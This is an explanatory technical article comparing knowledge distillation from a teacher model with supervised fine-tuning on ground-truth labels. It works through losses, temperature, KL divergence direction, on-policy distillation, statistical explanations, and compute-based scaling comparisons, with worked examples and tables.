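# Distilling from a teacher model or fine-tuning on labelled ground truth: when each applies

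## What are the two methods, and what does each need?

Knowledge distillation and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both train a machine-learning model on examples, but the answers in those examples come from different sources. In SFT, a developer takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of general data, and trains it further on inputs paired with ground truth, meaning answers that someone has measured, checked or judged to be correct. In distillation, the model being trained, called the student, learns to reproduce the answers of another model, called the teacher. Developers mostly distil to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one, but the teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student.

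Both methods use the same training loop. The student makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far it is from the target, and the training program slightly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The target is a human's answer in fine-tuning and the teacher's answer in distillation.

### The two losses on one photograph

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cars, trucks and carrots. A good one will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, and will mistake it for a carrot much less often than that (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*).

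A human labeller marks a photograph "car". This is a hard label: it names one answer and nothing else. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a hard label comes down to a single term,

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q(\text{car})$$

where *q*(car) is the probability the student gives to "car". With natural logarithms, a student at 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 and a student at 1 has a loss of zero. How the student splits the other 0.3 between truck and carrot makes no difference.

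The teacher supplies a soft label instead, a probability for every answer. A network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit *z*, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits for this photograph are 5, 2 and 0.

| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
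| Logit | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at *T* = 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability at *T* = 4 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

At temperature 1, the soft label is nearly the same as the hard label. The teacher assigns "truck" about seven times the probability of "carrot", but both probabilities are too small to affect the loss much. At temperature 4, the wrong answers get almost half of the target probability, so the student has to learn that this car looks more like a truck than a carrot. Raising the temperature changes how much of the loss depends on the wrong answers, but it adds no information, since the same three logits produce both rows.

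The distillation loss compares the two models at the same temperature:

$$L_{\text{KD}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The factor *T*² compensates for softening, which scales the gradient used to update the weights by roughly 1/*T*². After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

For example, two student models might both give "car" a probability of 0.7, but the first gives "truck" 0.2 and "carrot" 0.1, while the second gives "truck" 0.1 and "carrot" 0.2. Both have a loss of 0.36 on the hard label. On the teacher's soft label, the second student's loss is higher than the first's by 0.03 at temperature 1 and by 0.29 at temperature 4.

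When correct labels exist as well as a teacher, a developer can use both, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{KD}}$$

Setting λ = 0 gives fine-tuning on ground truth, and λ = 1 gives pure distillation. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the soft ones. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried a range of λ values on language models and found that the student's performance barely changed across values above 0.5. Lower values helped only when the teacher was particularly weak.

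The best temperature depends on the task and the student. In a digit-recognition test, Hinton and colleagues found that anything above 8 worked about equally well for a student with 300 or more units in each layer, but a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. For language models, Busbridge and colleagues tested values from 0.5 to 10 and found that 1 worked best at every model size. They suggest that a photograph has one true label, so softening the teacher's probabilities helps reveal what it has learned about the other labels, whereas a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, which the teacher's ordinary probabilities already describe. This seems plausible, though they did not test it separately.

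Bucila and colleagues published the basic idea in 2006 as "model compression", before it was called distillation. As Ba and Caruana describe it in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the method runs unlabelled data through a large, accurate model, collects its scores, and trains a small model on them. In the 2006 work the large model was an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, and a single neural network with a thousandth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) often matched it. Ba and Caruana trained the student to copy the teacher's logits directly, minimising the squared difference. Hinton and colleagues introduced the temperature and the word "distillation", and showed that copying logits is a special case of their method. When the temperature *T* is high and the logits are centred on zero, the gradient on a student logit *z* whose teacher counterpart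 is *v* is about (*z* − *v*)/(*NT*²) before the *T*² correction, where *N* is the number of classes. This is proportional to the gradient of the squared difference between the two logits.

### Distilling a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token is a classification problem like the photograph, with tens of thousands of possible answers. The input is the prefix, which is everything written so far. Supervised fine-tuning sums −log *q* over the tokens of a human-written answer. Distillation involves more choices, including how much of the teacher's computed output to use and where the text comes from.

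A developer who can run the teacher can train the student to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position of an existing text. People call this matching logits, though the student usually matches the probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes training the smaller ones this way.

The resulting targets can differ considerably from the ground truth. In *ALRA* (2026), a study of distillation during pretraining, the teacher's top choice matched the actual next token at only 53% of about 3.9 million positions. The teacher wasn't necessarily wrong at the other 47%, because its distribution estimates all the possible continuations and the text records only one.

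Busbridge and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, storing the teacher's full distribution takes about 129 kilobytes per position, or some 260 petabytes for their whole training corpus. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11, but mixing the ground-truth tokens back in at λ = 0.7 brought the loss to within 0.01 of its value with full distributions. This is a good practical reason to use the mixed loss.

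Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used a lighter method to compress translation systems. They trained a teacher, had it translate every source sentence in the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if humans had written them. The student therefore gets one hard label per position. With the simplest search, the teacher's chosen sentence held only 1.3% of its total probability on average for the German–English pair, so the method discards nearly all of the teacher's distribution over possible translations. It still beat word-by-word matching on English-to-German and did about as well on Thai-to-English.

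Training on teacher-written text also has the advantage of needing only that text from the teacher. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls this black-box distillation, and uses "white-box distillation" for methods that use the teacher's probabilities or internal states. Many commercial models don't expose their logits (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026), so outsiders have only the text to work with. This has shifted the meaning of "distillation". According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the technical sense is matching the teacher's full output distribution, but in everyday use the word now means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

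All of this is off-policy distillation, meaning that the student learns from text it did not write. Later it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores answers that the student writes. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) have the student write a whole answer to a prompt, compute the teacher's next-token probabilities at every prefix in that answer, and update the student towards them. If the student makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, it gets guidance on what to write after that mistake, which the teacher's own solution could not provide.

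The same problem arose earlier in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert. If the learner has a small error rate ε in the situations the expert visits, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with ε times the square of the task's length, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and so to more mistakes. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches slows that growth, provided the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this remedy to DAgger, an algorithm from 2011.

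That proviso matters for language models, since a capable teacher can give poor guidance after a bad prefix. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the question correctly by itself, gave low scores to the phrases where the student went wrong, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. The score measures agreement with the teacher at that point in the text, so a wrong answer can score well.

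The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; edition of 29 November 2026) lists on-policy distillation among the core stages of training a language model after pretraining.

### Forward and reverse KL

To "match" a distribution, a developer needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It gives different results in its two directions. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's,

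$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and reverse KL over the student's. Both are zero when the models agree exactly. A question with two possible answers, A and B, shows how they come apart:

| Teacher (A, B) | Student (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
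| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the upper row, the student almost never gives answer B, which the teacher gives half the time. Forward KL is high and would go to infinity if the student stopped giving B altogether, while reverse KL would never exceed 0.69. In the lower row, the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives, and reverse KL is the larger of the two.

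Song and Zheng write the distillation loss at temperature 1 as the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. The entropy depends only on the teacher, so the student can lower the loss only by lowering the KL. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that training on text sampled from the teacher has the same target, because each token is a draw from the teacher's distribution.

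*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the choice between forward and reverse KL would hardly matter if the student could copy the teacher perfectly, but real students rarely have the capacity. Gu and colleagues argue that a small student does better with reverse KL. Open-ended questions have more good answers than such a student can represent, and forward KL makes it spread its probability so widely that it generates text the teacher would hardly ever write. Reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few of the teacher's main answers and leave out the rest.

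Busbridge and colleagues found the opposite in pretraining, where the student's loss on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The two results can be reconciled because the studies evaluated their students differently. Gu and colleagues judged the quality of the answers their students produced. Loss on real text is an average over what people wrote, so it penalises omissions, as forward KL does. Agarwal and colleagues compared several divergence measures and concluded that the best one depends on the task, with reverse KL tending to give better but less varied text.

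The choice of KL direction does not depend on the source of the text. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL for much of their on-policy work, and Thinking Machines use reverse KL.

### What each method needs

| | Fine-tuning on ground truth | Matching the teacher's logits | Training on teacher-written text | Scoring the student's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs with known answers | Any relevant text | Prompts | Prompts, and a student that already writes passable answers |
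| Correct labels | One for every input | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Access to a teacher | None | Probabilities over the vocabulary, or the top few | Text only | Probabilities for the student's tokens, throughout training |
| Teacher's competence | No teacher; the labels must be right | Good predictions on the chosen text | Good answers of its own | Good predictions after the student's mistakes too |
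| Who bears the cost | Whoever measures, checks or writes the answers | Whoever trains the teacher and runs it over the text | Whoever trains the teacher and pays for its writing | Whoever trains the teacher and runs it alongside the student |

The compute needed for distillation depends heavily on whether training the teacher is counted. Busbridge and colleagues divide the total into training the student, running the teacher to produce targets, and training the teacher. A company whose teacher already serves customers can leave out the last item, but a laboratory that needs one small model and has no teacher must count all three. The compute needed to run the teacher also varies with the method. In on-policy distillation, the student, which takes less compute to run, generates the text, and the teacher needs only a single pass over the finished text to score it.

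The two methods are easy to confuse in practice. A team that asks a chatbot to label ten thousand customer emails and then runs a standard fine-tuning script on the result is distilling. Agarwal and colleagues describe Kim and Rush's distillation method as supervised fine-tuning on teacher-generated outputs. The code and the loss here are the same as in fine-tuning on ground truth, but the reason for trusting the labels differs. A ground-truth label is backed by a measurement, a check or a person's judgement, while a model-written label is backed only by the teacher.

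Most teachers learned from ground truth. Agarwal and colleagues' main experiments used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on the correct outputs for each task. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their main teachers on roughly 12,500 instructions and responses that people had written. A distilled student may therefore depend on the people who wrote the correct labels, even if it never sees those labels itself. Both studies also fine-tuned the students on ground truth before distillation, so their experiments measure the gain from adding a teacher to labelled data, not from replacing the labels with a teacher.

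## Why can a teacher's answers teach more than correct labels?

A student often does better when trained on a teacher's answers than on the labels directly, even though most teachers learned from labels and make mistakes of their own. One statistical explanation is that even an entirely correct set of labels can give a noisy picture of the task.

### A label is a single draw

Suppose a roadside camera takes blurry photographs, and among those that look almost the same, 70% show a car and 30% show a truck. The best prediction from such an image is a 0.7 probability of "car", but each photograph's label names only the vehicle that was there. In *Why distillation helps*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) describe a label as one draw from the true class probabilities, and a good teacher's answers as estimates of those probabilities.

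The developer wants a student *f* with a low average loss on new inputs,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\,\ell(y, f(x))\Big]$$

where $p^*$ stands for the true class probabilities and $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the student's loss if the answer is *y*. Training on hard labels replaces the sum with a single term, the loss on whichever answer came up. This estimate is right on average, so it has no statistical bias, but it varies with the luck of the draw. Menon and colleagues prove that a teacher supplying $p^*$ would give an estimate with the same average and a variance that is never higher. The two variances are equal only if each input has one possible answer, or if the student's loss is the same for all the possible answers.

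A real teacher only approximates $p^*$, so its answers have less variance than labels but introduce statistical bias. In the camera example, the true probability of "car" is 0.7, and a label counts as 1 for "car" and 0 for "truck". A single label used as an estimate of that probability has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the average of *n* labels has an error of 0.21/*n*. A teacher that always gives 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01, however many photographs it labels.

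| Number of labels | 1 | 5 | 21 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the labels' average | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.0021 |
| Squared error of the teacher | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared error of the best weighted mix | 0.0095 | 0.0081 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |

The labels work better once *n* exceeds 21, or 84 if the teacher were off by only 0.05. Adding labels reduces their error but leaves the teacher's unchanged, so the teacher's advantage shrinks. The bottom row shows why a loss that mixes the two sources can beat either one alone, although choosing the best weight requires knowing how wrong the teacher is.

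The break-even point also depends on how ambiguous the inputs are. If the true probability were 0.99, a single label would have an expected squared error of 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 of a teacher that is off by 0.1.

Few photographs have 21 labels each, of course. In a real dataset, *n* is closer to the number of labelled examples that the student treats as similar enough to learn from together. Menon and colleagues' general result has the same form as the example. For a student trained on *N* examples, the expected squared gap between the loss measured with the teacher's probabilities and the true loss is at most

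$$\frac{1}{N}\,\text{Var}\big[p^t(x)\cdot\ell(f(x))\big] + C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

where $p^t$ is the teacher's estimate and *C* is a constant. The left-hand term goes to zero as examples accumulate. The right-hand term, the teacher's distance from the truth, stays. This is only an upper limit and may be far above the actual gap, and the proof assumes that the teacher and student learned from separate examples.

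In the published version, *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021), Menon and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. With few examples, a student trained on those probabilities clearly beat one trained on labels, and the gap narrowed as they added more. They then distorted the teacher's probabilities without changing its top answers, so its accuracy stayed the same. Students trained on the distorted probabilities did worse than the one trained on the undistorted probabilities.

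A less artificial test used CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and an 8-layer student learned best from the 14-layer teacher. This may also be because a small student struggles to imitate a much deeper network. But Menon and colleagues found broadly the same trend with students of 14 and 20 layers, so a mismatch in size is probably not the whole explanation.

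Under the same account, raising the temperature helps because deep networks tend to be overconfident, and softening their outputs can bring them closer to the true probabilities. With a 32-layer teacher and a 14-layer student, a temperature of 2 gave the best probability estimates and 3 gave the best student, so the two optimal temperatures were close but not identical. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) also finds that teachers whose outputs are closer to the true probabilities make the student's training less noisy and its final accuracy higher. It recommends Bayesian teachers, which account for uncertainty in their weights, because their probabilities are more reliable.

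*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that none of this explains why the student's accuracy should improve, since the theory is about the loss. This is a fair criticism of the proofs, but the camera example suggests part of an answer. A teacher that gives "car" a probability of 0.6 favours "car" every time, and "car" is in fact the more likely class, while a single label is "truck" 30% of the time.

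The argument is weaker for a language-model teacher that returns only text, because each answer is sampled from the teacher's distribution, which adds back some of the noise. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, averaging *k* of the teacher's answers to each input makes the variance from this sampling proportional to 1/*k*.

### Similar classes, softer labels or easier targets?

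Hinton and colleagues instead attributed the benefit to the class similarities that soft labels reveal, which they called "dark knowledge". This is largely compatible with the statistical account, since a car that looks somewhat like a truck should have a true probability of "truck" above zero. But if class similarity were the whole benefit, distillation should not help on a two-class task, which has only one wrong answer.

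Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, ran this test by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two groups of 50. A small, older student network, LeNet, got 71.5% right after training on labels and 73.6% after distillation, so distillation can help without information about class similarity. That information may still contribute, since the same student improved much more on the original 100 classes, from 47.3% to 59.9%, though the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

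Another suggestion is that soft labels merely act as regularisation, a general term for methods that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. If so, a developer could get the same benefit without a teacher through label smoothing, which takes some probability from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over the others. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two while varying the amount of data. They trained a teacher on the full dataset, then trained students of the same design on part of it. On CIFAR-100 the results were as follows, with gains in percentage points:

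| Share of the data the student saw | Accuracy with labels | Gain from smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Smoothing hardly helped at any size, so softness alone can't explain the benefit. But when Lanzillotta and colleagues removed the softness by keeping only the teacher's top answer, the gains fell, especially with little data. The student therefore seems to need the particular probabilities the teacher gives.

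Harutyunyan and colleagues propose that a teacher's answers are easier for the student to fit. Their measure, supervision complexity, is

$$Y^{\top}K^{-1}Y$$

where *Y* lists the training targets and *K* is a matrix showing how similar the student treats each pair of examples. For a neural network, two examples count as similar if adjusting the weights to fit one also changes the prediction on the other.

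Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.8, and the targets run from −1 for "truck" to 1 for "car". If both are cars, the complexity is 1.1. If one is a car and the other a truck, the complexity is 10, because the student has to separate two images that it represents as nearly the same. A teacher that gives 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 1 and −1 reduces the complexity to 1.6 and still classifies both photographs correctly.

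The drawback of softer targets is that they leave a smaller margin between the classes, so the student can more easily choose the wrong one. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's error that is the sum of the teacher's error, a penalty for small margins, the complexity of the teacher's answers and a term for random variation in sampling. Raising the temperature lowers the complexity but increases the margin penalty, so the best temperature depends on the student.

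The paper's strongest evidence comes from changing the teacher during training. The researchers saved copies of the teacher as it learned, then trained the student on the early copies before the later ones. LeNet's accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 59.9% to 66.1%. This gain is hard to attribute to better information about the classes, because the early copies were less fully trained than the final teacher. A stronger student, a 20-layer network, gained nothing from the same method at the same temperature (71.4% against 71.6%). How easily the student can fit the teacher's answers seems to matter mainly when the student is weak for the task.

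In the most recent account, *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue that distillation makes training faster but doesn't lead to a better model. They study generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, and let the student see only some of the teacher's input features. Training on the teacher's answers and training on labels lead to the same final student, but the teacher's answers make each update less noisy because it no longer depends on which label happened to come up. The gain grows with the variance of the labels and nearly vanishes when each input almost always has the same label, much as in the camera example.

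This is compatible with the large gains in accuracy in the table above because the teachers differ. In Xie and colleagues' analysis of a fixed dataset, the teacher has learned from exactly the same examples as the student, so it has no further data to pass on. Lanzillotta and colleagues' teacher had seen up to fifty times as many examples as its student. And if each training step uses a new example, reaching the same accuracy in fewer steps means needing fewer labels.

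### How the advantage changes with more data

Lanzillotta and colleagues found the largest gains from distillation when the student had between 5% and 30% of the teacher's data. The pattern held for image classifiers and for small language models trained on books. When the teacher and student had the same design, training on labels caught up with distillation once the student had about as much data as the teacher had learned from. With more data than that, the distilled student levelled off slightly above its teacher's accuracy while the student trained on labels kept improving, as the camera example would lead us to expect. Other researchers have measured where this crossover falls for larger language models.

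The mechanism may differ between text and images. On images, distillation also made the student's internal features resemble the teacher's, although the student saw only the teacher's outputs. On text, the distilled student's features often resembled the teacher's less than those of a student trained on labels did.

In a more practical test, Lanzillotta and colleagues used teachers trained on a different, much larger collection of images. For each of six new datasets, they retrained only the teacher's last layer on the available labels. They then trained one set of students on those labels and another on the teacher's probabilities, with settings they had tuned for the labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

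| Dataset | Training images | Student trained on the teacher | Student trained on labels | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 1,880 | 37.0 | 28.4 | 67.4 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 54.7 | 53.4 | 45.2 |
| Caltech (objects) | 7,810 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 94.0 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Food | 75,750 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Students trained on the teacher's probabilities were more accurate than those trained on labels on the five smaller datasets, but clearly less accurate on the largest. The difference on the aircraft images is too small to be conclusive, since the accuracy of the students trained on labels varied by about four points between runs. The cars result is more surprising because the teacher was far less accurate than either student, yet its probabilities were still more useful for training than the correct labels. The teacher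 was also less accurate than both students on the food images, but there the student had over nine times as many labels, and copying the teacher reduced its accuracy. Because the six datasets differ in subject as well as size, they can't show how much of this pattern is due to size alone.

### Inputs that nobody has labelled

So far, both students have learned from the same inputs. A teacher can also label inputs that have no ground truth, which are usually much easier to collect. Menon and colleagues point out that with an unlimited supply of these inputs, the student's sampling error disappears and only the teacher's error remains. Distillation then helps if the teacher's error is smaller than the error the student would make by learning from the few ground-truth labels available.

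Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, measured how much these extra inputs matter. They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, and kept the labels for only 1% or 10% of them. The teacher was a large network that first learned general visual features from all the photographs without labels, then trained on the labelled ones. It reached 70.6% accuracy with 1% of the labels and 77.0% with 10%. The student was a smaller network, ResNet-50.

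| What the student learned from | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 12.3% | 52.0% |
| Labels, and the teacher on the labelled photographs | 23.6% | 66.2% |
| Labels, and the teacher on all photographs | 69.0% | 75.1% |
| The teacher on all photographs, no labels | 68.9% | 74.3% |

When only 1% of the photographs were labelled, a student trained only on the teacher's answers did as well as one also trained on the labels, because the teacher had already been trained on them. Most of the improvement came from the unlabelled photographs. Using the teacher's answers for the labelled photographs raised accuracy by 11 points, and using them for the unlabelled ones too added another 45.

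The first row understates how well training on labels alone can work, because that student, unlike the teacher, was not pretrained on unlabelled images. When Chen and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 the same kind of pretraining and then fine-tuned it on labels alone, it reached 57.9% with 1% of the labels and 68.4% with 10%. Distillation beats this fairer baseline by 11 points with 1% of the labels and 6 points with 10%.

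The unlabelled inputs don't have to belong to the task. In *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, Menghani and Ravi (2019) trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and had it assign digit probabilities to photographs of clothing. A student trained only on those photographs and probabilities got 96.2% of handwritten digits right, against the teacher's 99.5%. In another experiment, a teacher trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, which has none of the same classes. The student trained on those labels reached 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against the teacher's 84.7%.

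Correct labels could not have taught the student this, because a shirt is not any digit. The result is also hard to explain with the statistical account, since a shirt has no true probability of being a 7 for the teacher to estimate. The student learns how the teacher responds to shapes, some of which also occur in digits. This works less well when the two models process images differently. The digit teacher was a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, and a simpler student without that structure reached only 68.6% on real digits.

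### Can a teacher be better than the truth?

In Menon and colleagues' account, the ideal teacher gives the true probabilities. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, asked whether a teacher that differs from the truth in the right way could be even better. They studied linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of input features plus noise. Their teacher produces training targets using its own weights instead of the true ones. These targets are as noisy as real labels, so lower label variance can't explain any benefit.

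If the student has more examples than features, the best teacher uses the true weights, and no other teacher can outperform the labels. A teacher with distorted weights can outperform the labels only if there are more features than examples and the features differ in variance.

With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the student in this analysis takes the smallest. That choice shrinks its weights towards zero, only slightly for features that vary a lot but severely for those that vary little. Let $s_i$ be the fraction of feature *i*'s weight that survives the shrinkage. The best teacher multiplies each true weight by

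$$g_i = \left[s_i + \frac{\Omega}{1-\Omega}\cdot\frac{(1-s_i)^2}{s_i}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The teacher increases a feature's weight when $s_i$ is above Ω and reduces it when $s_i$ is below. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, Ω is about 0.5. A feature that keeps 90% of its weight in the student should then be increased by about 10% to offset the shrinkage. One that keeps 20% should be cut to about 29% of its true weight, because the student mostly can't learn it and its effect on the targets acts like extra noise. A cruder teacher that uses the true weights but drops the weakest features also trains a better student than the labels do, even though it contains less information than they do.

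This would be hard to exploit deliberately, because the formula for the best teacher starts from the true weights, which are what the student is trying to learn. The benefit is also limited. Ildiz and colleagues show that when the feature variances and the signal strength both fall off as power laws, the best teacher lowers the student's error at each dataset size but does not change the exponent, so the error declines with more data at the same rate as under true labels.

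Ildiz and colleagues also tried ordinary neural networks, with three small image classifiers as teachers and a larger pretrained network as the student. The student outperformed its teacher each time, but never matched the same network trained on correct labels. They attribute the shortfall to the small classifiers keeping features that, under their theory, a teacher should drop.

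## How much data or computing power makes the teacher unnecessary?

With enough labels, students that learn from ground truth overtake students that learn from a teacher, as happened with the food photographs. Busbridge and colleagues measured where this happens in language-model pretraining, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. "Ground truth" here means the next token in real text. Any text supplies these labels without anyone having to write or check them, so the choice between the two methods depends mostly on how much text and computing power the developer has.

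Busbridge and colleagues trained their students only on the teacher's probabilities and their comparison models only on the text. All the text came from C4, a collection of English web pages, and the teachers and students trained on different parts of it. They measured the loss on unseen real text, where lower is better.

### Predicting a student's loss

For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens of real text, the loss follows

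$$L(N,D) = E + \big(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

*E* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, because text is partly unpredictable. Busbridge and colleagues estimate it at 1.22. Their coefficients give a loss of 2.37 for a model with 1 billion (1B) parameters trained on 20B tokens, and 2.02 for a 7B model trained on 140B tokens.

If the 7B model becomes the teacher of the 1B model, a longer formula applies:

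$$L_S = L_T + u\,v\,w$$

with

$$u = \big(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\big)^{\gamma'}, \qquad v = L_T^{-c_0}, \qquad w = \big(1 + (r/d_1)^{1/f_1}\big)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad r = L_T/\tilde{L}_S$$

- $L_T$ is the teacher's own loss on real text. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have exactly this loss, and everything after the plus sign is the cost of copying imperfectly.
- $u$ covers the student's own limits. It shrinks as the student gets more parameters, $N_S$, or more tokens, $D_S$.
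- $v$ grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.
- $w$ depends on $r$, which compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens of real text. $w$ is close to 1 when the teacher is far ahead. As that lead disappears, it falls towards zero and the student ends up with roughly its teacher's loss. The constants $c_1$, $d_1$ and $f_1$ set where the fall happens and how sharp it is.

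For the 1B student on 20B tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.019 + 2.26 × 0.167 × 0.692 = 2.28, compared with 2.37 on real text. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the formula to 697 distillation runs, and its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

### How many tokens replace the teacher?

Applying the same coefficients to other token counts and to a smaller student with 198 million parameters shows how the teacher's advantage shrinks. The teacher is the 7B model throughout.

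| Student's training tokens | 20B | 100B | 500B | 2,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198M student, real text | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.41 |
| 198M student, distilled | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.43 |
| 1B student, real text | 2.37 | 2.24 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 1B student, distilled | 2.28 | 2.21 | 2.15 | 2.13 |

Training on real text catches up with distillation at around 300B tokens for the small student and 1.7 trillion for the larger one. These figures are very approximate, because the two losses are so close by then that a 1% error could move the crossing point a long way, and the second figure is far beyond any run in the study. The finding that the larger student needs more tokens to reach this point is more reliable. A larger model keeps improving on real text for longer, so a teacher can save it time over a longer stretch of training.

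With unlimited text, distillation and training on real text reach the same loss if the teacher is the best possible one for the student's size. This is expected because distillation changes how a network learns but not what it can represent. With any other teacher, training on real text eventually produces the better model.

Beyer and colleagues found in 2022 that image classifiers benefit from very long distillation. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure why their result differs, but they note that Beyer's student models trained repeatedly on a limited set of images, while their own students rarely trained on the same text twice.

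### Counting the cost of the teacher

So far, the teacher has been free. As a rough rule, running a model with *N* parameters takes 2*N* operations per token, and training it takes three times as many. The total for the student's training, the teacher's logits and the teacher's own training is then

$$\text{operations} \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

where $D_T$ is the number of tokens in the teacher's training. Training the 1B student on 20B tokens costs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The 7B teacher's logits add 2.8 × 10²⁰, and training that teacher on 140B tokens adds 5.9 × 10²¹, almost fifty times the cost of training the student. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count, because the 2*N* rule leaves out work that matters in small models with long inputs.

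They consider four scenarios, depending on which of the teacher's costs the developer has to pay. A fair comparison spends the same total on training the 1B student on real text instead:

| Costs counted | Total operations | Real text for the same cost | Loss, real text | Loss, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20B tokens | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Also running the teacher | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 67B tokens | 2.27 | 2.28 |
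| Also training the teacher, with its logits free | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 1,000B tokens | 2.14 | 2.28 |
| Everything | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1,047B tokens | 2.14 | 2.28 |

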